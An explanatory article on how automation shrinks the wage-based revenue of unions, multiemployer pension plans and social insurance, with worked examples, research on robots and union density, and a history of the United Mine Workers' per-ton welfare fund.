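# Automation and the revenue of unions, pension funds and social insurance

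## How unions, pension funds and social insurance are paid for

Trade unions, pension funds and social insurance systems depend on paid work for much of their money. A union collects regular dues from its members, usually a share of their pay. A pension fund for builders or truck drivers collects a sum from the employer for each hour that a member works. A government pays old-age pensions largely out of a tax on wages. This works well enough while total wages grow with the economy. When a machine or a computer program takes over a job, the output continues but the wage stops, along with the payments that went to the union, the fund or the state.

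Automation is only one reason why this income falls. The share of US employees who were union members fell from 20.1% in 1983 to 10.0% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). Employers' opposition and labour law contributed to that decline, as did automation.

### Four kinds of income

Unions are funded mainly by dues, which they calculate in different ways. According to the United Auto Workers' (UAW) *Your Dues at Work* (2025), an hourly-paid member with the right to strike owes two and a half hours' basic pay for each month in which they work at least 40 hours. A salaried member owes 1.44% of basic pay. Both rates drop once the union's strike fund reaches $850 million and go back up if it falls to $650 million. Members of the United Steelworkers (USW) owe 1.45% of gross wages plus two cents for every hour worked, up to a cap, according to USW Local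 13214's *Your Dues at Work* (2025).

If a member earns $30 an hour and the employer cuts their monthly hours from 160 to 120, they still owe $75 a month under the car workers' formula. Under the steelworkers' formula, their dues fall by a quarter, from $72.80 to $54.60.

The second kind of income comes from employers and goes to a joint benefit fund, a trust that union and employer trustees run for the workers' benefit. Many of these funds are multiemployer plans, in which many firms in one trade pay into the same fund, so a worker who moves between them keeps earning the same pension. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Multiemployer Defined Benefit (DB) Pension Plans* (2026), employers usually contribute a dollar amount per hour worked, which the union contract fixes for several years. Other contracts charge a percentage of pay, and a few charge an amount per ton or container,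 which is known as an output levy.

The third kind is the payroll tax, a tax or compulsory contribution on wages that usually pays for social insurance (old-age pensions, disability benefits, health care or unemployment pay). The largest American example, the Social Security tax, takes 12.4% of wages up to a yearly ceiling, half from the worker and half from the employer, and provides 91% of the retirement fund's income, according to the Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026).

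Investment returns are the fourth kind of revenue, and for some institutions the biggest. According to *State and Local Government Contributions to Statewide Pension Plans* (2026), by the National Association of State Retirement Administrators, investment earnings provided 59% of the revenue of American public employees' pension funds from 1995 to 2024, employers 30% and employees 12%. Unions have investments too. The union researcher Chris Bohner, in *Labor's Resurgence Can Continue Despite Trump* (2024), put the net assets of American unions at $35.3 billion in 2023.

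### Rate times base

One identity covers all four:

income = rate × contribution base

An institution's contribution base is the quantity to which it applies its rate, which may be members, hours, wages, output, profits or assets. For an investment fund, the base is its assets and the rate is the return on them. If its base shrinks, an institution can maintain its income only by charging a higher rate, finding a second base or spending down its savings.

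American unions have mostly responded to falling membership by charging each member more. In *It's Time to Tap into Labor's Fortress of Finance* (Labor Notes, 2022), Bohner added up the reports that large unions file with the Department of Labor. Between 2010 and 2021 the unions lost more than 700,000 members, but average dues rose 40%, from $778 to $1,089 a member, and total revenue rose by a third, to $18 billion. Investment and rental income helped, but about 85% of the money still came from fees on members, according to City Journal's *Fortress Unionism*, which draws on the same research. A union's revenue can therefore grow while its membership shrinks, at least for a decade or so, but the union cannot raise dues very far before members start to ask what they get for the money.

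Automation can shrink a base in three ways. The simplest is that fewer people work, which lowers every base that counts members, hours or wages unless the remaining workers work more hours or earn more.

Employers may instead keep their workers but cut their hours or pay. The effect on revenue then depends on what the contribution or tax is based on. A pension plan that collects $5 per hour worked loses income when hours fall but not when hourly pay falls, while a payroll tax brings in less in both cases.

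The last way is harder to see because nobody has to lose a job or take a pay cut. Output grows while pay grows more slowly or not at all, so the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, declines. The income of a wage-based fund then falls behind the economy, even while it rises slowly in dollars. This strains the fund if its costs, such as hospital care, grow with the economy.

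Researchers disagree about how likely the labour share is to fall far. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest that machines able to do virtually all economically valuable work may gradually erode labour income as a tax base. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) in Washington thinks this worry is overdone. It calculates that the US labour share would have to drop from 57% to roughly 52% in a single year before tax revenue fell at all, and that growth would make up the loss a year later. The average decline over the past 73 years was 0.1% a year.

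ITIF's result covers all taxes, however, including those on profits and other income, which grow when wages lag. A fund financed only from wages can withstand a smaller fall in the labour share. ITIF's revenue figures imply growth of about 4% in the year. At that rate, total wages start to shrink once the labour share falls below about 55%, a drop of two points rather than five. A two-point drop in one year would still be far outside past experience, so the historical record supports ITIF's view on the speed of any decline. The record is less informative about machines of the kind that Korinek and Lockwood have in mind.

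### A pay-as-you-go pension in numbers

In a pay-as-you-go system, today's contributions pay today's pensions. Nicholas Barr, an economist at the London School of Economics, gives the condition for balance as Barr (2002), in *Reforming pensions*:

sWL = PN

Here s is the contribution rate, W the average wage, L the number of workers, P the average pension and N the number of pensioners. The left side is the identity again, the contribution rate times total wages, and the right side is the total cost of the pensions.

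If 100 workers earn $50,000 each and their contributions pay 30 retirees $20,000 each, the pensions cost $600,000 a year and total wages are $5 million, so the contribution rate has to be 12%. If machines then replace 20 of the workers and the other 80 earn the same as before, total wages fall to $4 million and the rate has to rise to 15% to pay for the same pensions. If the government leaves the rate at 12%, it collects $480,000 and can pay each retiree only $16,000.

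This assumes that the 20 who lost their jobs claim nothing from the system. If ten of them retire early on a full pension, the cost rises to $800,000 and the rate to 20%.

Wage growth can repair the gap, but only under a condition that is easy to miss. Rearranged, the formula reads

s = (P/W) × (N/L)

The ratio of retirees to workers, N/L, has risen from 0.30 to 0.375. To get back to a 12% rate, the ratio of the average pension to the average wage, P/W, has to fall from 40% to 32%. With the pension at $20,000, the average wage has to rise 25% to $62,500. This takes about 11 years if wages grow 2% a year faster than prices, and about 22 years at 1%. Barr stresses that retirees in this case still receive the real pension they were promised, and that their pensions fall only relative to wages.

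If pensions rise as fast as wages, wage growth does not lower the rate at all, because P/W stays the same. A 25% pay rise brings total wages back to $5 million, but it also lifts the pension to $25,000 and the cost to $750,000, so the rate is still 15%. Most real systems lie between fixed pensions and pensions that fully follow wages. If pensions rise half as fast as wages, to $22,500, the rate falls to 13.5%.

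If 80 workers with machines produce what 100 workers produced without them, output per worker has risen by 25%. Pay can rise by the same 25%, which would fully restore the contribution base. If pay stays at $50,000, the $1 million no longer paid in wages goes to the owners of the machines, before subtracting the cost of the machines. A 12% charge on that $1 million would raise $120,000, the amount missing from the pension budget. Proposals to fund social insurance from profits, value added or a tax on robots are based on this arithmetic.

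### Funded pensions

Funded pensions pay benefits from assets that workers and employers saved and invested beforehand. NASRA expresses this as C + I = B + E, meaning that contributions plus investment earnings equal benefits plus expenses. Many systems pay from both savings and current contributions. Barr and Diamond (2008) class these as partially funded and note that people often call them pay-as-you-go.

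Barr long argued that funding does not protect pensions from an ageing population. The similar hope that funding protects them from automation rests on the fact that a fund keeps its assets when there are fewer workers. In *The Truth About Pension Reform* (2001), written for a general audience, Barr explains that retirees live on goods other people produce, and a smaller workforce produces fewer of them. In a pay-as-you-go system, the contribution base shrinks. In a funded system, a large generation of retirees tries to sell its shares to a small generation of workers, and share prices fall. If the retirees hold bank deposits instead, their spending drives up prices. Either way, the pension buys less because both systems are short of output.

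Automation is a different case, because output does not fall. *Pension design and the failed economics of squirrels* (Barr, 2021) states outright the premise that Barr starts from, that younger workers have to produce most of what pensioners consume. As machines produce more, this premise weakens, and so does the argument that funded and pay-as-you-go pensions are nearly equivalent. A fund that owns shares in the firms that profit from the machines receives some of the income that used to be wages. A pay-as-you-go system receives none of it unless the government changes the contribution base.

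The advantage goes only to people who already have savings in the fund, and a worker who loses a job at 30 stops contributing. It also depends on someone buying the assets when retirees sell. In Barr's model the buyers are younger workers, whose demand for shares rises with their wages, so if wages stall, the fund has to find other buyers or pay pensions out of dividends.

A funded plan can also run short after a bad year on the stock market and need contributions again. Many multiemployer plans are exposed to this risk. Of their 11.4 million participants in 2023, the Congressional Research Service counted 4.2 million still in covered work. The rest had retired, had left covered work with a pension still to come, or were surviving family members. Any extra contributions therefore have to come from the hours worked by little more than a third of participants.

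### What an American employer may pay for

If wages shrink as a source of revenue, a union might ask the employer for a share of the output instead. U.S. law limits where that money can go. Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, codified in the U.S. Code's *Liabilities of and Restrictions on Labor and Management* (2022), makes it a crime for an employer to pay "any money or other thing of value" to a union that represents or seeks to represent its workers, or to that union's officers. Requesting or accepting such a payment is also a crime.

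The section has nine exceptions. Some cover ordinary dealings, such as the settlement of a lawsuit, a purchase at the market price, or wages for a union officer who also works for the firm. The exceptions that matter for income cover dues and joint benefit funds.

An employer may deduct dues from a worker's pay and send them to the union if the worker has agreed in writing. The worker cannot be bound to that agreement for more than a year, or past the end of the union contract. Because the dues come out of the worker's own wages, the deductions stop when the job is eliminated.

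An employer may also pay into a trust for the "sole and exclusive benefit" of employees and their families. Employers and employees must have equal numbers of trustees, an outside umpire must settle deadlocks, an auditor must check the accounts every year, and pension money must be held in a separate trust. The law lists what the trusts may provide: medical care, pensions, insurance, unemployment benefits, holiday and severance pay, training, scholarships, child care, help with housing, and legal services, except for suits against the employer or the union. A last exception allows payments to joint labour-management committees.

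A written agreement must state the basis of the payments to a trust, but the law does not prescribe one, so payments can be based on hours or tons of coal. The money's permitted uses do not include organising new workplaces, strike pay or political campaigns, so a union that wins a dollar for every container can use it for pensions but not to hire organisers. Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, prosecutors need not prove that a payment outside the ordinary-dealings exceptions had a corrupt purpose.

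A union can partly get round this by bargaining for higher pay and collecting dues on it, but that still requires members on the payroll. Federal law bars unions from giving dues money to federal candidates, as the UAW explains to its members, so only members' voluntary contributions to the union's political fund can go to those candidates. Automation could therefore leave a union with a rich pension fund and very little money for its own activities.

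If output stays the same while paid work falls, and pay per worker does not rise enough to make up the difference, the main contribution bases should change as follows.

| Institution | Contribution base | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| US unions | Members' pay, sometimes hours | Falls |
| Multiemployer pension plans, as in trucking | Hours worked, plus invested assets | Contributions fall; returns may hold |
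| US Social Security | Wages up to a yearly ceiling | Falls |
| Coal miners' welfare fund | Tons of coal | Holds |
| Dockworkers' container payments | Cargo handled | Holds |
| Performers' funds | Recordings sold, or performers' pay | Depends on the contract |
| Social insurance in France and Italy | Wages, plus wider income or value added | Falls in part |
| Robot and token taxes (proposed) | Machines, or the use of AI models | Rises |
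| Swedish wage-earner funds | Company profits and wages | Profit part holds or rises |

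## Union membership and dues where machines replaced workers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14.7 million union members in the United States in 2025. Of these, 7.3 million worked in the public sector, where they made up 32.9% of employees, and 7.4 million worked in the private sector, where they made up 5.9%. In the 1950s more than a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank close to the labour movement.

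Union membership grew by 411,000 in 2025, the largest gain since 2008, according to *The State of the Unions 2026* (Manzo and Bruno, 2026). It is too early to call this a turnaround, because the figures come from a household survey that asks only a quarter of its sample about unions, and a government shutdown prevented the October interviews. The share of employees in unions rose from 9.9% to 10.0%, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as "little changed".

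### Members lost and members never gained

Union membership fell by only 17% between 1983 and 2025, from 17.7 million to 14.7 million, but density halved because the number of employees also grew, from about 88 million to 147 million. If density had stayed at its 1983 level of 20.1%, unions would have had 29.5 million members in 2025, 14.8 million more than they did. Only 3 million of that gap comes from the fall in membership. The other 11.8 million are members unions would have needed to gain as the workforce grew.

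These net figures understate the unions' private-sector losses, because private-sector membership fell by about 4.5 million over the period while public-sector membership grew by about 1.6 million. Still, the distinction between membership and density matters for revenue. Where members pay a percentage of their wages, a rise of about a fifth in real pay over 42 years was enough to make up for a 17% fall in membership. Density matters more for bargaining, since an employer whose competitors are all non-union has more reason to resist a union's demands.

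Automation can reduce both union membership and union density. When a robot replaces a unionised welder, the union loses a member and that member's dues. If the next job in the region then opens in a non-union warehouse, density falls too, although the union loses no further dues.

The dues that unions lose when a machine replaces workers depend on whose work it does. Union members make up 13.6% of workers in transportation and warehousing and 7.7% in manufacturing, but only 1.3% in professional and technical services and 0.8% in finance. Software that replaced bank analysts would hardly affect union revenue, but replacing office and administrative staff would reduce it noticeably, because 1.4 million of them are union members.

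### A model in which skilled workers leave

The share of private-sector workers in the United States who belonged to unions fell from 24% in 1980 to 12% in 1990. *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante, 2001) proposes one explanation, that technology can weaken unions even when it eliminates no union jobs.

They start from the observation that unions compress pay, so that skilled members earn less than they could elsewhere and unskilled members earn more. Skilled workers accept this because the union also gives them something, such as training or insurance against bad times. In simplified form, a skilled worker stays as long as

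union wage + value of union benefits ≥ wage elsewhere

Suppose an electrician earns $36 an hour under a union contract, values the benefits at $5 an hour and could earn $40 at a non-union firm. She stays, because the union job is worth $41 to her. New technology then makes her skills more valuable, and the outside wage rises to $44. The union has to keep pay differences small, so it raises her wage only to $37. The union job is now worth $42 to her, and she leaves. Her productivity no longer helps raise her unskilled colleagues' wages, and the coalition behind the union breaks up. She does not consider their loss when she decides, so the union can collapse even where workers as a whole would be better off keeping it.

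In the data presented with the model, among American men between 1976 and 1992, union membership fell fastest among the young until the late 1980s, and college enrolment began to climb around 1980, just as union density began its steep fall. This is what one would expect if young people were training for jobs outside the unions' reach. But much else changed around 1980, and the model does not estimate how much of the decline technology caused. Acemoglu and colleagues say that technology was only one factor.

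### Robots and union density in Western Europe

Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, tried to measure the effect of industrial robots on union membership in 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018. Few of these countries publish membership by region, so the researchers used the European Social Survey to estimate how likely people of a given age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region were to be union members. They then weighted these probabilities by the number of such people in the census. The estimates closely track independent regional data from Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom.

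Agnolin and colleagues measured a region's exposure to robots by combining the growth of robots per worker in each manufacturing industry with that industry's share of the region's jobs before the robot boom. A region that specialised early in car-making thus scores high. Strong unions may themselves push firms to automate, so comparing exposure directly with union density could mislead. The researchers therefore isolated the part of exposure predictable from worldwide advances in computing, such as cheaper computers and faster chips, and from the share of each industry's work that robots could do.

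One study found that an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, or 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered union density by 34.4% of a standard deviation. After removing lasting differences between regions and changes common to a whole country, that standard deviation of density is only about half a percentage point. The effect is thus about 0.18 points, roughly half of what density lost in an average year in the countries studied (0.38 points). The estimate does not show what share of the total decline robots caused, because the method removes anything that affected all regions of a country in the same year, including any nationwide effect of robots.

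Union density seems to have fallen because employment shifted between industries. Agnolin and colleagues found that industries that bought more robots, which had more union members to begin with, lost part of their share of employment to less unionised ones. They found no clear drop in density within the industries that bought more robots, but the statistical test is weaker here than for regions, so they could have missed a modest effect.

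Overall union density can fall when jobs move from factories to services, even if density within each sector stays the same. A region with 40 factory workers, half of them union members, and 60 service workers, 10% of them members, has 26 members among 100 workers. If ten jobs move from the factory to services, the region has 15 members in the factory and 7 in services, and overall density falls from 26% to 22%. To get back to 26%, the unions would have to raise density in services from 10% to almost 16%.

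In these data, job loss in unionised plants and the failure to organise new work are parts of the same process. The European firms in earlier studies mostly cut factory jobs by hiring fewer people, which left the older and more unionised staff in place. The jobs that replaced factory work are harder to organise because logistics workers often work alone, and many are employed by subcontractors whom the main firm can easily replace. In a shorter article, *Robots restructuring and union retreat*, Agnolin and colleagues argue that this structure of employment, not a loss of interest in collective action, threatens union power.

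### Robots and union members in the United States

Union membership can be counted more directly in the United States, where unions must file yearly reports with the Department of Labor and false reports can lead to heavy fines or prison. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) used membership figures from more than 30,000 local unions, grouped into 412 congressional districts, from 2004 to 2014. To separate cause from effect, he predicted each district's robot use from the spread of robots in the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

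Balcázar found that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the number of private-sector union members in a district by 2.6%, or about 700 people. It also took 139 workers out of collective bargaining but had no significant effect on strikes. Public-sector unions, whose members' work is harder to automate, showed no significant effect, as expected if the method is picking up automation rather than a general local decline. Balcázar estimates that union density fell by 0.07 points, but this understates the decline because he had to divide each district's members by the whole state's workforce.

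By a rough calculation, industrial robots would account for about a sixth of the decline in American private-sector union membership between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, whose measure of exposure Balcázar adopted, estimated that the United States added about one industrial robot per thousand workers in those years. At Balcázar's rate, that would have reduced private-sector union membership by 2.6%. The actual fall was about 15%. The calculation applies an estimate from one period to another and leaves out computers, automatic telephone exchanges and mining machines, some of which replaced workers decades earlier.

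Balcázar believes that robots mainly weaken the incentive to join a union, much as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The effect on union density was stronger in districts where the share of college graduates had grown more, and it remained after he removed the effect of robots on employment. The European explanation could still be correct, because a factory worker who moves to a non-union warehouse leaves the union without changing total employment in the district. His data cover districts, so it is hard to tell from them whether workers left the union or the industry.

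The average may also mislead, because Becher and Stegmueller, in *Machines Against Workers?*, found that the effect of robots on unionisation varied significantly across 722 American labour markets. A union might do well where automation makes its members more productive and the firm expands, and badly where machines simply replace them.

### Labour law and trade

The most popular explanation for the decline of American unions is that employers became more hostile to them and the law gave workers less protection, an explanation that does not involve automation. Many accounts treat President Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 as the turning point, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that unions' organising activity had begun to decline before the strike. They also cite research finding that the shift from manufacturing to services explained only a fraction of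 the fall in union density in Britain and the United States. That finding is a reason to be cautious about applying the European robot results to the 1980s.

Twenty-six states have "right-to-work" laws, which forbid contracts that require every worker a union represents to help pay for it. Workers there can benefit from the contract without paying dues. According to Manzo and Bruno, union density is 5% in these states and 14% in the others. Some of the gap surely predates the laws, since they are easiest to pass where unions are already weak. The Economic Policy Institute, which campaigns against these laws, estimates that repealing them and state restrictions on public-sector bargaining would raise national density from 9.9% to 14.4%. Even if this is right, density would remain well below its level in 1983, when many right-to-work laws were already in force.

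Research reviewed by Agnolin and colleagues found that Chinese imports slightly reduced union density within American manufacturing but increased union membership in health care and education, where unions are stronger. The loss of factory jobs therefore need not weaken unions overall if workers' next jobs are unionized.

### Federal unions without payroll deduction

In 2025 American federal unions lost much of their income in a few weeks, for reasons unrelated to automation. President Trump signed two executive orders directing agencies to end union contracts covering more than a million federal workers, citing national security. Agencies began ending payroll deductions for dues soon after the first order in March.

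According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Federal Union Contract Purge Draining Groups’ Resources* (2026), the American Federation of Government Employees told a court in May 2025 that it was losing about $2.9 million every two-week pay period, or roughly $75 million a year. The union cut its staff by nearly 60%. The National Treasury Employees Union had received 94% of its dues through payroll deduction. Both unions have since set up systems for members to pay directly, but these take more time and money to run.

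Over the same year, the number of federal employees who were union members rose from 1.06 million to 1.12 million, and union density among federal employees rose from 25.3% to 27.2%. The survey behind these figures counts people who say they are union members, whether or not the union receives their dues. A union can therefore keep its members and still lose income because nobody collects their dues.

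Judging by Wisconsin's experience, this may not last. The state's Act 10 of 2011 ended payroll deduction of dues for many public employees and limited their unions to bargaining over wages, with raises capped at inflation. Public-sector union membership there has since fallen by about 30%. The federal orders go further in one respect by removing the contracts altogether, but the unions were still fighting them in court in April 2026.

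### Fewer members, more money

Bohner, who counted the rise in dues and revenue after 2010, argues by contrast that the loss of members is "not necessarily a financial crisis for organized labor", and that unions have grown wealthy enough to pay for far more organising. He uses the same annual filings as Balcázar, which leave out unions that represent only state and local government workers.

His figures for 2010 to 2021 are less impressive after inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 24% in those years, so the 40% rise in average dues was only about 13% in real terms, and the rise of a third in revenue only about 7%. Unions also lost only about 5% of the 14.7 million members they had in 2010, so the figures are little help in predicting what happens to a union that loses half its members to machines.

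A union's wealth can keep growing after its revenue starts to fall, because its net assets rise in any year in which dues and investment returns exceed spending. For example, a union with $100 million in assets that collects $50 million in dues, spends $48 million and earns 5% on its investments ends the year $7 million richer. If its spending stayed constant, its dues could fall to $43 million, a drop of 14%, before its assets stopped growing. Strike funds also add to wealth, because a union that rarely strikes keeps building its fund until it reaches a target, such as the car workers' $850 million.

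Union assets can rise while membership falls if unions run surpluses or the things they own gain value. The $35.3 billion in net assets that Bohner counted for 2023, about two years of revenue at the 2021 level, could have built up only in these ways. An inflation-adjusted yearly series would show how much of the total is recent and how much is due to rising share and property prices. The total also doesn't show how assets are distributed among unions. A union with $100 million in the bank cannot lend its reserves to the members of another union that has just lost its payroll deductions unless its own members agree.

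### Where unions run unemployment insurance

In a few countries, workers have more reason to join a union when machines threaten their jobs. Under the Ghent system, named after the Belgian city that pioneered it in the early twentieth century, unions administer unemployment insurance, usually with large state subsidies. Sweden, Finland and Denmark have versions of it. Workers who fear unemployment join the fund, and most also join the union. In the data of Agnolin and colleagues, regions where union density was around 80% in 2002 include East Middle Sweden and North and East Finland. They also find that density fell faster in highly unionised regions, by a predicted 5.4 points per decade, compared with 3.3 points in a region that started at 10%.

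Governments can weaken the link without intervening in the unions themselves. In January 2007 a new centre-right government in Sweden sharply raised the fees that members of unemployment funds had to pay, and abolished the tax deductions for those fees and for union dues. Union density fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008, according to the sociologist Anders Kjellberg. That six-point drop is about the same as the average loss over 16 years in the 15 countries in the robot study. The government lowered the fees again in 2014, but density among manual workers did not recover.

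In Finland, the link between union membership and unemployment insurance weakened after an independent fund opened in 1992 and offered the insurance without union membership, at a lower price than a union and its fund together. The economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo concluded that this competition was the main reason for the rapid fall in Finnish union density that followed, and that changes in the composition of the workforce explained a much smaller part.

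## Coal miners: a welfare fund paid by the ton

A union that expects machines to take its members' jobs can ask employers for a payment that does not depend on how many people they employ. The United Mine Workers of America (UMWA) won such a payment in the soft-coal industry in 1946, under John L. Lewis, who led the union from 1920 to 1960. For each ton of coal they produced, mine operators paid a fixed sum, called a royalty, into a welfare fund.

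### How the miners got the royalty

In 1945 the union proposed a royalty of 10 cents a ton to pay for medical care, according to West Virginia's online encyclopedia, e-WV. The operators refused that year and the next, and the miners went on strike on April 1, 1946. President Truman ordered his Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, to seize the mines. Krug then negotiated an agreement with the union that included a royalty of 5 cents a ton. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1973) records that the rate rose to 10 cents in 1947 and 20 cents in 1948.

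The union controlled this early money so freely that Senator Robert Taft said "practically the fund became a war chest". His complaint helped produce the rules on joint benefit funds in Section 302 of the Taft-Hartley Act. The coal agreement of March 1950 therefore set up a new trust under those rules, with one union trustee, one from the operators and one neutral. The royalty rose to 30 cents a ton, then in October 1952 to 40 cents, where it stayed for 19 years. The contract fixed only the royalty, and the trustees decided what benefits it could pay for. At first these were a pension of $100 a month from age 60 and hospital care for miners and their families.

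Much of the bargain between the union and management was informal, but the Supreme Court wrote in a 1965 case that the union "agreed not to oppose the rapid mechanization of the mines" in exchange for higher wages and payments into the fund. Justice Stephen Breyer quoted that passage in a 1998 dissent and wrote that the miners also thought they had management's assurance of continued pensions and health care.

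Machines already loaded 69% of underground coal in 1950, and they loaded 86% in 1960, according to the National Mining Association's *Growth of the Bituminous Coal Mining Industry in the United States* (2016). Lewis agreed to the pace of a change he probably could not have stopped. Output per miner rose from 6.8 tons a day in 1950 to 12.8 in 1960 and 19.9 in 1969.

### Fewer miners, the same money

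The table multiplies each year's tonnage by the royalty in force for most of that year. The last column shows what the fund would have received if operators had paid the royalty on every ton mined in the country.

| Year | Tons mined (millions) | Miners at work | Royalty per ton | Royalty if all coal paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 516 | 415,582 | 30 cents | $155 million |
| 1955 | 465 | 225,093 | 40 cents | $186 million |
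| 1960 | 416 | 169,400 | 40 cents | $166 million |
| 1965 | 512 | 133,732 | 40 cents | $205 million |
| 1968 | 545 | 127,894 | 40 cents | $218 million |
| 1971 | 552 | 145,664 | 40 cents | $221 million |

Between 1950 and 1960 the number of miners fell by 59%, while the royalty due rose by 7%. A higher rate per ton accounts for much of this difference, because tonnage fell by 20%. At 30 cents a ton, the royalty due in 1960 would have been $125 million.

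A charge on labour would have raised far less. In 1950 the royalty came to $2.03 for each day a miner worked (6.77 tons at 30 cents). The union could have bargained for that daily sum instead and raised it by a third, as it did the royalty, to $2.71. Miners worked about 76 million days in 1950 and 32 million in 1960, so the operators would have owed about $88 million in 1960, roughly half what the charge per ton came to.

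The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the lost jobs to competition from other fuels as well as to machines. That competition reduced the demand for coal until 1962. The smaller tonnage would have cut the days worked by 20% if output per miner had stayed at its 1950 level, but the actual cut was 58%. Part of the rise in output per miner came from the move to surface mining, where a worker produced more than twice as much as one underground.

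A levy on output falls short when employment grows faster than output. A federal safety law of 1969 slowed underground work, so mines had to hire more miners. From 1969 to 1971 the number of miners rose by 17% while tonnage fell by 1%, so the fund had more families to cover but no more income. In November 1971 the operators agreed to raise the levy to 60 cents a ton, and then in steps to 80 cents by November 1974. Consumer prices had risen by about half since 1952, so 60 cents bought only about what 40 cents had bought then.

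### Miners who lost their benefits

The money did a lot of good at first. A history in the magazine Southern Exposure (1978) reports that by the end of 1955 the fund had provided rehabilitation to 97,000 disabled miners. Of 1,113 who had been confined to bed, 1,041 became able to walk or use a wheelchair. The fund paid for clinics with salaried doctors, and in 1955 and 1956 it opened ten hospitals in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia.

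But the fund paid benefits almost entirely out of current royalties, and when tonnage fell by 18% between 1957 and 1961 the trustees cut benefits. From July 1960 a miner lost his medical cover one year after his last regular job with an employer under the union contract. By Southern Exposure's count, 35,000 miners lost their health cards at once under this rule, and thousands of widows and dependants also lost their cover. In February 1961 the trustees cut the monthly pension from $100 to $75, and it did not return to $100 until October 1965.

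The 1960 rule hit miners who had lost their jobs to machines. Their right to benefits still depended on their jobs, although the royalty no longer did. The pension rules had a similar effect, because a miner needed 20 years' service within the 30 years before he applied. A man who worked from age 20 until he lost his job at 45 had 25 years' service, but by age 60 only 15 of those years fell within the last 30, so he got no pension. The trustees relaxed this rule in 1965, though mainly for miners who had not yet left the industry. A 1973 court settlement eased it for older cases and was expected to affect about 17,000 miners and widows.

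Because of layoffs, the hospitals also lost patients whose bills the fund would have paid. In 1962 the trustees put all ten hospitals up for sale, and the mission board of the United Presbyterian Church bought them for $8 million, nearly all of it federal money. Miners protested with unofficial strikes. In eastern Kentucky, groups of them drove from mine to mine trying to close those that were non-union or did not pay the royalty.

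Some operators under contract fell behind on their royalties. The arrears ran at $5 million to $9 million a year, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Blankenship v. Boyle* (1971). Between 1962 and 1966 the trustees tried to force the worst offenders to pay by cancelling their miners' health cards, apparently expecting the operators to pay to avoid a strike. About 7,000 miners lost their cards because of their employers' debts, and the court held that the trustees had acted unlawfully. Union organisers added to the arrears by telling 16 to 18 small operators that they did not have to pay in full.

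The fund lost much more to coal mined outside the union contract. In the year to June 1968 it received $163.1 million in royalties, which at 40 cents a ton represents 408 million tons. The country mined about 549 million tons, so the fund collected royalties on only about three quarters of the coal. (The court elsewhere gives yearly receipts of $170 million to $185 million, which would put the share at about four fifths.) That year's shortfall was about $56 million, and overdue payments can explain at most a sixth of it. A levy on output means that a fund's income doesn't depend on the number of jobs, but it raises money only from output that a contract covers.

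The royalty also gives uncovered mines an advantage. In 1960 coal sold for $4.69 a ton on average, so an operator who didn't pay the 40-cent royalty could undercut a union mine by more than 8% from this saving alone. In 1964 the union tried to close the gap with a clause that charged operators 80 cents a ton for coal they bought from mines that had not paid the royalty. The National Labor Relations Board ruled the clause invalid that August. The union eventually got the ruling overturned, but the clause still bound only operators who had signed it. Steel companies and other firms that mined coal for their own use had signed a contract without it.

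### The union's bank

Miners and widows sued the trustees in 1969. Judge Gerhard Gesell found that since 1950 the fund had kept all its accounts at the National Bank of Washington, in which the union owned 74% of the voting stock by the time of the trial. Large sums earned no interest there. At the end of fiscal 1967 this cash came to $75 million, 44% of everything the fund had.

The operators' first trustee had objected as early as August 1950. Lewis and Josephine Roche, the neutral trustee, ignored him, and Gesell noted that Roche "never once disagreed" with Lewis. The defendants argued that the fund needed ready money in case a strike stopped the royalties. Gesell replied that it could have held short-term government securities and cashed them within half an hour. He concluded that Lewis, Roche and the bank's president had conspired to benefit the bank and the union, although Lewis gained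 nothing personally. He removed Roche and the union's president, Tony Boyle, as trustees, ordered the fund to leave the bank, and limited damages to three years' losses to avoid crippling the union.

The idle cash caused a scandal, but the interest lost on it was about one sixteenth of the shortfall on coal for which operators paid no royalty. At 5%, about what short-term government securities paid in 1968, the $70 million then lying idle would have earned $3.5 million a year, enough for some 2,500 pensions.

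Gesell also found that the fund had bought shares in electric companies, and that Lewis had let the union's allies vote them to press the companies to burn union coal. Some defendants said this was consistent with the trustees' duty, since more union coal meant more royalties for the beneficiaries. A fund paid by the ton does benefit when more union coal is mined, but Gesell rejected the argument because trustees owe their loyalty to the beneficiaries alone and these purchases mainly served the union and the operators.

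Boyle became a trustee in June 1969, with a union election approaching, and the next day he pushed through a rise in the monthly pension from $115 to $150. He told the operators' trustee, falsely, that he had Roche's vote. The increase added about $30 million a year to the cost of benefits. In fiscal 1968 benefits had cost $152 million and the fund's income had been about $168 million, so on those figures it would spend about $14 million a year more than it received. Boyle expected the union to win a higher royalty at the next negotiations, and it did in 1971.

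### Paying for the retired miners

By 1968 the fund had about 70,000 pensioners, and some 80,000 working miners were under the national contract. This ratio had been easy to overlook because the royalty on a given tonnage was the same whether 80,000 or 400,000 men dug the coal. It became a serious problem once tonnage under the contract began to shrink and medical costs began to climb.

A federal pension law of 1974 required the union and the operators to split the fund into separate pension and health plans. Until 1978 the royalty was fixed, and the trustees cut benefits to fit the income. That year the union and the operators changed the financing, according to the summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), so that operators had to contribute whatever was needed to maintain benefits for as long as they stayed in the coal business. This protected retirees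 from cuts like those of 1960, but it gave every operator a reason to leave, and each departure raised costs for those that remained.

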